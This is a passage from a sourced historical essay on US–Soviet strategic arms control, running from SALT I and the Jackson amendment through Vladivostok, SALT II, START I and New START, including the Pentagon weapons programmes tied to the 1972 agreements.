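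The 70 or so tubes on existing diesel boats were exempt as long as they held old missiles, so the immediate danger was that better missiles would be put in them. The military risk was small because a navy would have had little reason to design a missile solely for diesel boats.

The political risk was much larger. The Joint Chiefs had dropped their request about newer missiles on the Golfs to give Nixon a warmer endorsement, and two months later Kissinger gave up much of the protection the signed text still provided. He did so three days after the Foreign Relations Committee approved the agreements and ten days before the full Senate voted on the ABM Treaty. Senators debated the Interim Agreement until mid-September without knowing about the Clarification.

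The loophole was probably a drafting mistake, since Kissinger gained nothing obvious from it. During the summit, Smith had warned him in a message published by the Office of the Historian that it was easier to state the conditions on submarines than to write them in a form "that could be explained logically". The private channel made such mistakes more likely because it left out people who might have caught them, such as Zumwalt.

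Jackson disclosed the Clarification in June 1974, as Nixon prepared for another summit in Moscow. At a press conference on 24 June, Kissinger denied that any secret agreements existed, according to the catalogue entry for the Vincent Voice Library's *Excerpts of press conference* (1974). He could argue that the Clarification only interpreted a published text. But it changed which missiles counted, and Congress had not seen it when approving the agreement.

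The rule that closed the loophole counted submarine missiles flight-tested since 1965, whatever kind of submarine carried them, so a new missile would count even on a diesel boat. The old missiles on the Golfs stayed exempt.

Discovering the loophole helped Jackson more than the loophole could have helped the Soviet navy, because he had argued for two years that the White House negotiated carelessly and now had a signed document to prove it.

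### Did the people matter more than the amendment?

The amendment only urged the president to seek equal limits, whereas Rowny took part in the negotiations. He held his post for more than six years under three presidents, longer than anyone else on the American team, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. Allison's removal also showed other officers what could happen to a witness who contradicted Jackson. It is hard to prove that any of them held back as a result, but they would have had good reason to.

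The agency's position seems to have hardened too. A 1976 memorandum, written under Iklé, described the American position as the product of "repeated efforts on our part to satisfy Soviet concerns" and held that Moscow should make the next move. By then officials elsewhere in Washington were just as pessimistic about the talks, so Iklé may have made little difference.

The main argument on the other side is that Nixon told his negotiators to treat overall numerical equality as a fundamental principle of a permanent agreement on 18 November 1972, while Smith and Allison were still in their posts. By then the Joint Chiefs had wanted equal aggregates for a year, and would have told any representative to defend them.

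Rowny did not control the delegation either. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, it proposed a freeze on MIRVs in May 1973, two months after his appointment, before the Soviets had accepted equal totals and over the protests of Moorer and the deputy secretary of defense. A few days later Johnson asked for permission to tell the Soviets that the two sides would not need exactly equal numbers of ICBM launchers if an agreement limited MIRVs, a suggestion unlikely to come from a delegation under Jackson's control.

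The amendment probably mattered more than Rowny's appointment for the terms of the next agreement, mainly because any treaty would have to pass the Senate that had adopted it. The appointment mattered more for the vote, because senators would want to hear from the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation whatever the negotiators agreed. Rowny, who owed his place to Jackson, eventually testified against the treaty.

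## Were the promised weapons built, and did they undercut the limits?

The United States eventually built most of the offensive weapons that the Joint Chiefs and Laird tied to the 1972 agreements, though later than planned. It kept none of the missile defences. Most of these programmes began before the agreements. The cruise missile was the main exception, and it became one of the hardest problems in the next round of talks.

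A few days after the Chiefs sent their memorandum of 2 June, Laird asked Congress for $168 million for a programme of "assurances", according to Poole. This was a small sum for strategic weapons, since the administration asked for $1.7 billion for Trident alone the following year. Most of the money for the weapons the Chiefs wanted was in the ordinary defence budget, and would probably have been there without a summit.

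The Senate had passed one military spending bill just before it took up the agreements, which upset Muskie. But the *Department of Defense Appropriation Act, 1973* (1972), which provided the year's money, became law on 26 October, three weeks after both agreements entered into force. By then it was too late for the Chiefs to withhold their support for the agreements.

### What the Pentagon had already planned

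In January 1971, sixteen months before the summit, the Chiefs recommended having 135 B-1 bombers and 72 Trident missiles by mid-1980. In their last proposal before the signing, dated 17 May 1972, they asked for 135 B-1s and eight Trident submarines by mid-1981.

The Joint Chiefs did not at first all want both the B-1 and Trident. In December 1971 Admiral Zumwalt of the Navy suggested confining the B-1 to research and development, because he thought B-52s with better missiles and decoys could still get through Soviet defences. General Ryan of the Air Force wanted to put off a decision on Trident. Six months later the Chiefs jointly asked Laird to keep both programmes moving. Poole does not explain the change, but the agreements probably made it easier for each service to accept the other's weapon.

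The freeze changed almost nothing in the American plans for ICBMs. The Chiefs' proposal of 17 May would have left 1,045 in 1981, and the programme the Pentagon chose that September would have left the same number in 1979. Nixon had complained to Kissinger the year before that "nobody has ever proposed building more Polaris" or more Minuteman missiles. MIRV deployment also stayed on schedule. A plan of January 1971 called for 550 Minuteman IIIs by 1979, and the Air Force had 550 at the end of 1976.

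Trident's timetable did speed up. In 1971 Packard planned to delay the first submarine until the 1984 fiscal year, but by September 1972 the Pentagon wanted to start twelve submarines between the 1974 and 1978 fiscal years and have two in service by mid-1979. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) attributes this to Laird's wish to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up. The Chiefs' plan already included the eight submarines nine days before Nixon signed. The talks, and the Soviet construction that went on during them, therefore probably did more to speed up Trident than the signed agreement did.

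### Trident and the B-1

In 1973, Congress nearly delayed the Trident submarine by two years. A subcommittee under Senator Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat, voted unanimously to cut $887 million from the $1.7 billion request, according to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1973–1976*. Supporters of the cut argued that the Navy could save a great deal by putting the new missile into existing Poseidon submarines.

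The Armed Services Committee backed the Trident cut by 8 to 7, then reversed itself by the same margin after Zumwalt obtained a proxy vote from Barry Goldwater, who was fishing off California. On 27 September 1973 the full Senate rejected the cut by 49 to 47. A year earlier 88 senators had voted for the Interim Agreement. The Chiefs' support for SALT may have won votes for Trident, but the margin was only two votes.

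The first Trident submarine entered service in 1981, three years later than the administration's target of 1978 but about two years earlier than the date Packard had in mind before the summit.

A panel of experts told the Air Force that the B-1 bomber had no major technical problems but that its schedule looked unrealistic. The Pentagon compared the B-1 with an equal-cost force of B-52s carrying long-range cruise missiles and preferred the B-1. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved production in December 1976. Carter, who had called the bomber wasteful during his election campaign, cancelled it in 1977. President Ronald Reagan later revived it, and a modified version entered service in 1986.

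### The missile defences

In June 1971 the Joint Chiefs wanted twelve Safeguard sites by 1980, but the 1972 ABM Treaty allowed only two. Soon after the signing, Pentagon officials suggested defending Washington with radars they had meant for Malmstrom and for Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. In September 1972 the Defense Department approved construction around both Washington and Grand Forks.

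Congress provided no money for the Washington site. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer, 1986*, Moorer recalled members asking how they could "protect me and leave my constituents naked". He thought they had missed the point. He was right on strategy, because the site would have protected the people and communications needed to order a response, but the members probably understood how it would look to voters.

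In 1974 the two governments cut the treaty's allowance to one site each. The next year Congress ordered the closure of Grand Forks, the only site the United States had finished. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

Hard-site defence was already a research programme before the treaty. The Department of Defense presented it in its plans for the 1973 budget as a way to give Minuteman more protection if needed later. The department also argued that its missile defence work would "provide incentive to the Soviets to negotiate meaningfully at SALT". That reason mostly no longer applied once the Soviets had signed, and the treaty allowed such defences at only one field of silos. The United States never deployed hard-site defences.

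The military case had also weakened. According to the official history of the Department of Defense, the Chiefs thought in autumn 1972 that a Soviet first strike on Minuteman would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Even so, they made continued research a condition for agreeing to further talks.

### More powerful MIRVs

After the signing, the Pentagon suggested, among other things, a higher-yield warhead for Minuteman III. To destroy a hardened silo, a warhead must be very accurate or very powerful, and ideally both. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, told Kissinger in 1974 that "Poseidon is not a very good weapon" because its small warheads could not destroy such silos. The new Minuteman warhead, the Mark 12A, was due to enter production in the 1977 fiscal year, and the Air Force began putting it on missiles at the end of the decade.

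The Interim Agreement allowed all of this. The Mark 12A was also the kind of improvement most likely to worry Moscow, because it made American ICBMs more dangerous to Soviet ones without adding launchers.

### The cruise missile

The Navy was already studying longer-range cruise missiles for use against ships, and on 2 June the Chiefs asked only for faster early work on a submarine-launched missile. Laird went further within a month of the summit, asking Congress for $20 million to start a strategic version with a nuclear warhead and the range to strike the Soviet Union from the sea. Congress gave him $4 million.

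Huisken calls this debut "abrupt and unheralded", because the United States normally argued for years about whether it needed a new strategic weapon. He thinks neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, had a convincing reason for it. Laird wanted to send Moscow a message. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might one day stop ballistic missile warheads, so he wanted a small weapon that flew low.

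American officials also wanted a cruise missile for bargaining. The Soviet Union had its own cruise missiles on ships and submarines and, early in SALT I, apparently refused to discuss them. The officials concluded that the Soviets would have little reason to negotiate over these missiles until the United States had something comparable. Walter Locke, the naval officer who managed the programme, recalled that a Pentagon captain phoned him that June and told him to spend the money on work the Navy could use afterwards. The captain evidently expected the programme to last a year.

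The Navy also did not know where to put the missile. According to the Naval Submarine League, Laird proposed converting the ten oldest ballistic missile submarines to carry it, but Navy leaders objected to the cost. Tests then showed that a missile narrow enough for an ordinary torpedo tube could fly far enough, so the Navy did not need special submarines.

By 1980 the missile could fly more than 2,000 miles and land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. It was about 20 feet long and 21 inches across, and on radar it looked about as large as a seagull. It found its way in four steps:

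1. Before launch, technicians load digital maps of the ground height at points along the route.
2. As the missile crosses one of these points, its radar measures the height of the ground below.
3. A small computer compares the measurements with the map and works out how far the missile has strayed.
4. The computer corrects the course, and the missile steers itself to the next point.

Cruise missiles were harder for arms control inspectors to verify than silos because nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its tests or what carried it. A short-range anti-ship missile could look much like a nuclear missile that could reach Moscow. The Interim Agreement depended on satellites counting large, fixed launchers, a method that worked badly for cruise missiles.

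The cruise missile Laird had asked for quickly got Soviet attention. In early 1973 Soviet negotiators proposed banning cruise missiles of intercontinental range, as well as sea-launched ones designed to strike targets on land, which covered Laird's weapon. On 3 March the Joint Chiefs decided to oppose any limits on cruise missiles launched from aircraft or surface ships. They would accept equal numbers on submarines, at or below the Soviet level of 450 to 460, provided these did not count towards the main total of strategic weapons.

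The missile then became harder to give up. By early 1975 the Soviet government was clearly worried about it, while American officials still had no settled use for it, so Moscow had a chance to limit it in return for few concessions. In early 1976 Kissinger tentatively agreed to ban the missile, by then called Tomahawk, from submarines and to allow only ten on each of ten cruisers, according to the Naval Submarine League. No treaty followed. Huisken writes that growing enthusiasm for the missile in the United States and among its allies left American negotiators with less and less room to bargain. After Carter cancelled the B-1, an air-launched version became central to the future of the bomber force.

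Huisken thought American officials had probably studied what would happen when both sides had such weapons, but he found no evidence that this influenced their decisions. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had tested an air-launched cruise missile over about 750 miles. Huisken inferred that Moscow had committed to the new missiles in 1975 or 1976. That timing would fit a response to the American programme but does not prove it was one.

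The cruiser *San Jacinto* fired the first Tomahawk used in combat at Baghdad on 17 January 1991, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. It carried a conventional warhead. The missile was useful to the Navy, but it was a different kind of weapon from the one Laird had described to Congress.

### Moorer's complaint

| Programme | What the Pentagon sought in 1972 | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
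| Trident | Twelve submarines started by 1978, the first in service that year | Funded it, and rejected a two-year delay in 1973 | First submarine in 1981 |
| B-1 | 30 aircraft by the middle of 1979 | Funded development | Cancelled in 1977, revived, in service in 1986 |
| Submarine-launched cruise missile | $20 million to start | Gave $4 million | Became a family of sea-, air- and ground-launched missiles |
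| Hard-site defence | Continued prototype work | Funded research | Never deployed |
| Defence of Washington | Construction of the site | Gave no money to build it | Never built |
| Grand Forks missile defence | Completion of the site | Funded it, then ordered it closed in 1975 | Closed |
| Improved MIRVs | A higher-yield warhead for Minuteman III | Funded it in later budgets | Mark 12A, in service from about 1979 |

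In the 1979 film *Salt Syndrome*, Moorer said he had supported SALT I because of Nixon's "firm commitment" to modernise American forces, listing Trident, the MX missile, the cruise missile, the B-1 and advanced research. A speaker then said that every programme promised in order to get SALT I had been "either canceled, delayed, or stretched out". This may have been the narrator, since the transcript marks a change of speaker before the line. Moorer made a similar complaint in 1986, that soldiers could not rely on politicians to keep such bargains.

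The American Security Council made the film to oppose SALT II, and television stations showed it more than 500 times, according to *The United States and SALT* (1979), an archive's introduction to the clip.

In 1979 the complaint was fair about Trident, which was three years late, and about the B-1, but it was wrong about the cruise missile. Congress had given Laird a fifth of what he asked for it, but by 1979 the Pentagon was developing several versions and had tied the future of its bombers to one of them. The film also claimed that the United States had no plans for a new strategic bomber until at least the 1990s, but the B-1 was in service by 1986.

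Moorer's list includes the MX, a large new ICBM, even though it was not among the programmes the Chiefs named on 2 June 1972. Their earlier plans had included an advanced ICBM, but the Pentagon did not choose a deployment date for the MX until August 1976. Moorer also left out the defence of Washington and the hard-site programme, although they were his strongest examples. Congress refused to build the first, and the second never left the research stage.

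Nixon could promise the Chiefs only that he would request the weapons, and he did. Congress kept most of the offensive programmes going but ended the defensive ones. Carter, who had made no such promise, cancelled the B-1 bomber.

### Did the new weapons cancel the limits?

Critics of SALT pointed to the number of warheads. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, wrote in *The SALT Process* in 1979 that American warheads had increased steadily since the first agreement, while Soviet warheads had more than doubled. The Defense Department's history concludes that SALT made the arms race worse because it did not limit MIRV technology and expressly allowed both sides to modernise. Poole writes more cautiously that the Interim Agreement stopped one part of the arms race "but probably spurred another".

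Poole's version fits the evidence better, though even "spurred" may be too strong for MIRVs. The United States put them on the number of Minuteman missiles it had planned before the summit. The Soviet Union first flight-tested an ICBM with MIRVs in July 1973, fourteen months after the signing. In August 1972 the CIA had predicted that Soviet MIRVs would arrive sooner than expected. A programme that far along must have begun before the agreement. Both countries were going to add warheads anyway, which the Interim Agreement allowed.

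Defenders could answer that the new weapons made the Soviets bargain. This was true of Safeguard, which Nixon gave up for limits on Soviet launchers. It was only partly true of the cruise missile. The threat of it brought Moscow into a discussion it had avoided, but the United States came to value the missile too highly to exchange it for much.

They could also argue that the arsenals would have been larger without an agreement. This is plainly right for missile defence, since the Chiefs wanted twelve sites and ended up with none. But the American launcher force would probably have been the same size either way.

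At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 missiles. The Joint Chiefs had been planning for 1,710 by 1984. By May 1975 they had slowed missile modernisation at almost every point to stay under the ceiling, and planned to keep some older missiles with single warheads. The limit was still only part of an outline for a treaty, but it had cut American plans by 390 launchers within six months. The Interim Agreement could not do this because it left MIRVs out, and both governments had wanted to stay free to deploy them. Leaving them out weakened the agreement more than anything Nixon promised the Chiefs.

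The critics have a stronger case that the promised weapons hindered the talks that followed. In March 1973 the State Department suggested a two-year freeze on testing MIRVs that were still in development. The Joint Chiefs decided to oppose any such moratorium, partly for technical reasons such as the difficulty of telling a new system from an improved old one. But they also feared that without MIRVs Trident, which they had requested nine months earlier to make the first agreement safe, would lose its rationale and Congress would cancel it.

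## Did the demand for equality bind later negotiators?

The demand for equality bound later negotiators on the total number of launchers and bombers, but on little else. Every treaty on strategic forces that Washington and Moscow have signed since 1972 set the same total for both countries. Jackson worried more about throw-weight and heavy missiles, on which SALT II did not provide equality, and his opposition helped keep that treaty from a Senate vote.

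### Trading launchers for MIRVs

When the second round of talks began in November 1972, the United States had about 2,200 strategic launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union about 2,500, according to the Department of Defense's history. Any equal total would be awkward, because a limit at the Soviet level would let the United States build 300 more weapons that Kissinger doubted Congress would pay for, while a limit at the American level would require the Soviets to scrap 300 and get nothing in return.

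The Joint Chiefs disagreed about how high the equal ceiling should be. Admiral Zumwalt wanted 2,000, because American plans for the rest of the decade came to between 2,051 and 2,137 and he saw little chance of funding for more. The Joint Staff's planners wanted to hold out for at least 2,500 until Moscow accepted the principle of equality. In May 1973 Nixon chose 2,350.

Kissinger was more interested in a trade in which the Soviet Union could keep more launchers if the United States kept more missiles with MIRVs. A limit on Soviet MIRVs would make the Minuteman silos safer for longer. Moorer told Nixon in March 1973 that this was a fantasy. He correctly predicted that the Soviets would neither dismantle their heavy missiles nor leave MIRVs off them, and wrote that "we simply cannot get there from here." He thought an equal total with freedom to mix was far more realistic.

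Nixon's instructions of May 1973 called for both equal totals and a freeze on MIRVs for ICBMs. Moorer and William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, objected that the delegation might get the freeze without equal totals. Poole writes that Nixon complained to Kissinger about "these goddamn Chiefs" and ordered them into line. But at the Washington summit in June, Brezhnev said he had no intention of stopping work on MIRVs, and Soviet tests began that summer. From then on, a freeze would have required the Soviets to abandon a weapon they had just got to work, while the United States kept hundreds of its own.

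In September 1973 two of Kissinger's staff pointed out that the American proposals required little or no sacrifice from the United States but would make the Soviets stop at least one new missile. They thought Washington would have to limit some of its real programmes, such as Trident or the B-1, but the Pentagon refused.

Two unequal offers followed in 1974:

- **March:** Brezhnev proposed extending the Interim Agreement to 1980, with 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union.
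- **June:** Nixon proposed extending it to 1979, with 1,100 for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union.

Both offers would have kept the Soviet lead in launchers for longer. The Chiefs opposed any extension, and Moorer warned Kissinger that prolonging the agreement "would create a problem in the Congress" unless the United States got something for it. The Soviets rejected a limit of 700. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, American officials concluded that Moscow must be planning more than that, since it had turned down the offer even though the unequal totals favoured it.

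The trades therefore failed mainly because the Americans wanted a much lower limit on Soviet MIRVs than the Soviets would accept in return for extending the 1972 totals. Resistance in Washington also mattered. At a Pentagon breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked Schlesinger about giving the Soviets an advantage in launchers in exchange for an American advantage in MIRVs. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and throw-weight. He wanted what he called essential equivalence, a rough balance in the weight the two missile forces could deliver.

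By October the government had reduced the problem to four options.

| Option | Launchers and bombers | Missiles with MIRVs | Heavy missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 each, falling to 2,000 by 1980 | No limit | 300 each |
| B | As in A, with equal limits on throw-weight | Equal limit on their throw-weight | 300 each |
| C | 2,250 American and 2,500 Soviet, falling to 2,000 and 2,200 by 1985 | 1,300 American, 1,050 Soviet | None |
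| D | Equal at first, then each side picks 2,000 or 2,200 for 1985 | 1,300 with the smaller total, 1,050 with the larger | None with MIRVs |

The Chiefs favoured option A and could accept option B. The White House briefing notes in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974* (1974) described equal totals as simple and the least restrictive for American forces, but as doing nothing to limit Soviet throw-weight or MIRVs.

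Option D, the cleverest, would have given each side the same choice, so the United States would not have been held to a lower limit than the Soviet Union even if the two chose differently. It arguably satisfied the wording of the Jackson amendment while allowing the kind of trade the amendment discouraged. However, it would have been hard to explain to anyone who compared only the two totals.

### Vladivostok

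Kissinger went to Moscow in late October and came back with a Soviet offer of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Brezhnev justified the difference by pointing to British and French submarines. Kissinger told Ford that the extra 200 would give Moscow no meaningful strategic advantage, and that American plans called for only 1,976: 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers "given the adverse political reaction you might suffer" otherwise.

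Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed that from October 1977 to the end of 1985 each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Each could choose its own mix. Brezhnev made a large concession by dropping his demand to count American aircraft in Europe. The text, in the Ford Library's *Strategic Arms Limitations Talks*, also committed both sides to start talks by 1980–81 on further limits and possible reductions.

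| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers when SALT II began | About 2,200 | About 2,500 |
| Vladivostok ceiling on launchers and bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Missiles with MIRVs in American plans or forecasts | 1,286 | 800 by 1980 |
| Vladivostok ceiling on missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,320 |

The American figure of 1,286 adds the 550 planned Minuteman IIIs to the Poseidons and Tridents in Kissinger's list. The Soviet figure is a CIA estimate. At the time of the summit, the United States had several hundred of these missiles in service and the Soviet Union was only beginning to deploy them.

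Ford presented the result as a restraint, saying in a public statement kept at the Ford Library that the ceilings were well below the forces both countries would otherwise have been expected to build. That was plausible for the Soviet Union, but the American ceiling was 424 above what the administration planned to have. Aviation Week (1974), a trade magazine with good Pentagon sources, wrote that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

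The agreement gave Jackson the equality he had asked for in 1972, but he attacked it within days. He thought its limits of 2,400 and 1,320 were too high and wanted Congress to send it back for renegotiation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*. Kissinger answered that Congress would then have to vote for an expensive build-up to give the Soviets a reason to accept less. Jackson's position was consistent, since he had proposed a limit of 1,760 earlier in 1974. Kissinger had called that proposal one-sided and unacceptable in a note he attached to Nixon's reply, *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*. It would have required the Soviets to give up about 740 weapons from their 1972 total and the Americans about 440. But Jackson's amendment set no upper limit, so Ford could satisfy it with a high ceiling.

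### What the amendment added

The Joint Chiefs had asked for equal totals since November 1971, and the Pentagon would have kept asking regardless of Jackson. A permanent treaty was also likely to be more equal than a five-year freeze, because the administration had defended the unequal limits of 1972 as temporary.

However, Nixon had ignored their request before the 1972 summit and adopted it only after the Senate passed the amendment. In 1974 Ford refused a gap of 200 launchers, although Nixon had accepted one of 648 in 1972. The military argument for equality had not become much stronger in those two years, and the American lead in warheads had grown. But 56 senators had since voted for equality, and the next agreement would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

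Kissinger's advice to Ford is the best evidence for this. Earlier in October he had urged the president to reject the Pentagon's case for absolute equality, because he did not believe that Congress, the public or the allies held "such a simplistic view of the strategic balance". Within weeks he was recommending equality on political grounds, though he still saw no military need for it. In the passage quoted in the Defense Department's history, he mentions the likely reaction but not the amendment. Republican conservatives would probably have attacked Ford for an unequal agreement even without the amendment, but it gave them an agreed standard and made it hard for the White House to argue that the numbers did not matter.

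Insisting on equality lost the United States a useful unequal trade. Before the Vladivostok summit, the administration had offered to stay at 2,200 launchers until the end of 1983 if the Soviet Union stayed 200 below the limit on missiles with MIRVs. This was a good bargain for Washington, which had no plans to use the 200 launchers it would have given up. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to equal ceilings from the start. The loss was probably modest, since the CIA expected the Soviets to have only 800 missiles with MIRVs by 1980.

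### What should count?

Equal totals made it more important to decide which weapons counted towards them, because either side could build as many uncounted weapons as it liked. Most of the disagreement was over the American cruise missile, which the Soviets feared could add 11,000 warheads outside the total, and the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber.

Soviet officials said the Backfire bomber was meant for targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. American intelligence thought it could bomb the United States and then land in Cuba, and expected the Soviets to have 375 by 1985. The Joint Chiefs wanted all of them counted toward the 2,400 ceiling. When Ford and Brezhnev argued about the bomber at Helsinki in the summer of 1975, Brezhnev angrily insisted that the American figures for its range were wrong. Ford replied that he had to use his own people's figures. The CIA soon cut its estimate by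 200 miles, but still judged that the bomber had intercontinental range.

Kissinger saw the weakness in the Pentagon's case for counting the Backfire bomber as a strategic weapon. If the ability to reach the United States on a one-way flight made the Backfire strategic, the same rule would cover American fighter-bombers based overseas, and the Soviets could revive the demand to count those aircraft that they had dropped at Vladivostok.

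The Pentagon complicated the negotiations by changing its position. In January 1976 Kissinger was in Moscow with a proposal, backed by the Defense Department, to limit cruise missiles on surface ships. Admiral James Holloway, standing in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then told Ford that the Navy had no plan to deploy cruise missiles on surface ships. Ford said he was "dumbfounded". That February he offered to leave cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber for later talks, with interim limits, and Brezhnev refused. General George Brown, who had succeeded Moorer as chairman, told Ford that he had "heaved a sigh of relief" at the refusal because he also had doubts about the offer.

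Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, repeatedly based his arguments on what Congress would accept. He told his colleagues that Congress would reject any agreement that did not limit the Backfire bomber. In a memorandum in early 1976 he warned against a deal that could not be ratified because it lacked "simplicity or symmetry or equity". The demand for equality gave the Pentagon a respectable reason to prefer no agreement, but it did not cause the deadlock, because the Soviets would have refused to count the Backfire under any formula.

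### Carter's deeper cuts

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting lower limits than Ford had agreed to. He spoke of "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward", according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT II. In February Jackson sent him a long memorandum urging much harder terms, especially on heavy missiles. Jackson also led the opposition to Carter's chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, whom the Senate confirmed in March. The vote was 58 to 40, and a treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted.

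Soviet leaders wanted to complete a treaty based on what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok. According to a Soviet record in the University of Maryland's digital archive, a Soviet official told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that the president's letter of 4 March did little to bring such a treaty closer. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance nevertheless took a new proposal to Moscow at the end of March.

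| Limit on each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and bombers | 2,400 | 1,800 to 2,000 | 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | No separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Heavy ICBMs on the Soviet side | No cut | 150 | 308 |

The main ceilings in Carter's proposal were equal, but the Soviet Union would have had to destroy half of its heavy missiles, while the United States had no heavy missiles. The limit of 550 ICBMs with MIRVs matched the number of Minuteman IIIs the Air Force already had. Carter offered to give up the MX, but it was still being designed. The Soviets rejected the proposal within days, along with a fallback that would have confirmed the Vladivostok limits and left the Backfire and the cruise missile for later talks. The negotiations took two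 more years and ended much closer to Ford's numbers than to Jackson's.

### Why the Senate never voted on SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to data the two governments exchanged, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. To reach the treaty's limit of 2,250, the Soviets would have to give up 254 and the Americans 33, which could come from bombers already in storage. The treaty therefore favored the United States in numbers of weapons, the measure that had dominated the 1972 debate.

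Opponents turned to issues the totals did not settle. The Soviet Union could keep 308 launchers for heavy missiles, and the United States could build none. The Backfire bomber did not count toward the totals, but Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range or build more than 30 a year. Croker (2012), in a study evidently written during the treaty fight despite its date, called the Backfire one of the opponents' most popular issues. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny, whom Jackson had put on the delegation, named the heavy missiles and the Backfire among the concessions that kept him from supporting the treaty.

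The complaint about heavy missiles had some basis in the Jackson amendment, since the SALT II treaty allowed them to one side and denied them to the other. But the United States had chosen smaller missiles long before and had no plans for heavy ones, so a right to build them would have been worth little unless Washington meant to use it or trade it. The treaty also let each side develop one new type of light ICBM, which allowed the United States to proceed with the MX.

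The Joint Chiefs supported SALT II without enthusiasm. Their chairman, General David Jones, told the Senate in July 1979 that it was "a modest but useful step", and the Chiefs pressed for more modern forces to go with it, as they had in 1972. Carter had approved the MX missile shortly before the summit, and in December he promised larger defence budgets.

These terms did not win Jackson's support. In a speech on 12 June, before the signing, he said that accepting a treaty that favoured the Soviets because the alternative was worse would be "appeasement in its purest form." Kissinger's staff had also argued that the alternative was worse when they defended the Interim Agreement, which Jackson had voted for.

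The Foreign Relations Committee approved the SALT II treaty by only 9 votes to 6 in November 1979. Nineteen senators wrote to Carter in December with serious concerns, and the Armed Services Committee, where Jackson was a leading member, adopted a report against the treaty by 10 votes to none, with seven abstaining. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never took up the treaty again.

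The invasion was the immediate reason the Senate did not vote, but Carter probably did not have 67 votes before it. Some of the 19 senators might have supported the treaty in return for more military spending. The others wanted changes that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Both countries still kept broadly to the main limits until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

### Did equal ceilings help or harm?

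The best argument for equal ceilings is that people could understand them. In 1973 Kissinger listed four things equality might mean: equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or equal ability to destroy the other country. Officials could argue for years about most of these, but anyone could compare two launcher totals without working out how many warheads were worth one heavy missile. General Brown recommended equal totals to the government's SALT panel in 1974 because they were simple and avoided verification problems. Ford told his advisers that the main achievement at Vladivostok was moving from non-equivalence to equivalence.

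The critics point out that equal ceilings tend to settle near the larger force. The Soviets would not make big cuts without getting something in return, and the Americans could not accept a lower ceiling than the Soviets', so the easiest ceiling to agree on was just below the Soviet total. The Defense Department's history similarly criticizes SALT as a whole for setting ceilings that allowed both arsenals to grow.

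Muskie warned in 1972 that the demand for equality would either wreck the talks or speed up the arms race, and he was half right. The talks did not produce a ratified treaty, though other disputes had more to do with that. But the United States did not build up to 2,400 launchers and bombers. It had 2,283 in 1979, including bombers in storage, and was planning for fewer.

The more serious harm was to American bargaining. Negotiators worked to win the right to launchers they did not want, when they might have given them up in exchange for tighter limits on Soviet MIRVs. But the Soviets had refused a limit of 700, and the last unequal proposal before Vladivostok would have lowered their MIRV limit only from 1,320 to 1,120, and only until the end of 1983. That seems a fairly small loss in return for removing the easiest objection to a treaty. Jackson's demand did more harm when he extended it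 to throw-weight and heavy missiles, where equality required the Soviets to rebuild their force or the Americans to copy it.

### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 avoided the problem of equal limits by setting the limit at zero for both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover British or French missiles, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

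The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) came closer to what Jackson had wanted than anything signed before his death in 1983. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It also halved the Soviet heavy missiles to 154 and set an equal limit on throw-weight, about 46 percent below the Soviet level. The Senate approved the treaty in October 1992 by 93 votes to 6.

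Even then, equality depended on the counting rules. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, up to a set number of aircraft, and a Soviet one as eight, although both could carry more. The negotiators could adjust these rules without changing the totals.

The equality principle deserves little credit for these results. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted to cut military spending, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the Senate voted on START I.

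### New START and the price of 71 votes

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, the American and Russian presidents, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The limits were equal, and the Senate fight was mostly about missile defence, verification and money.

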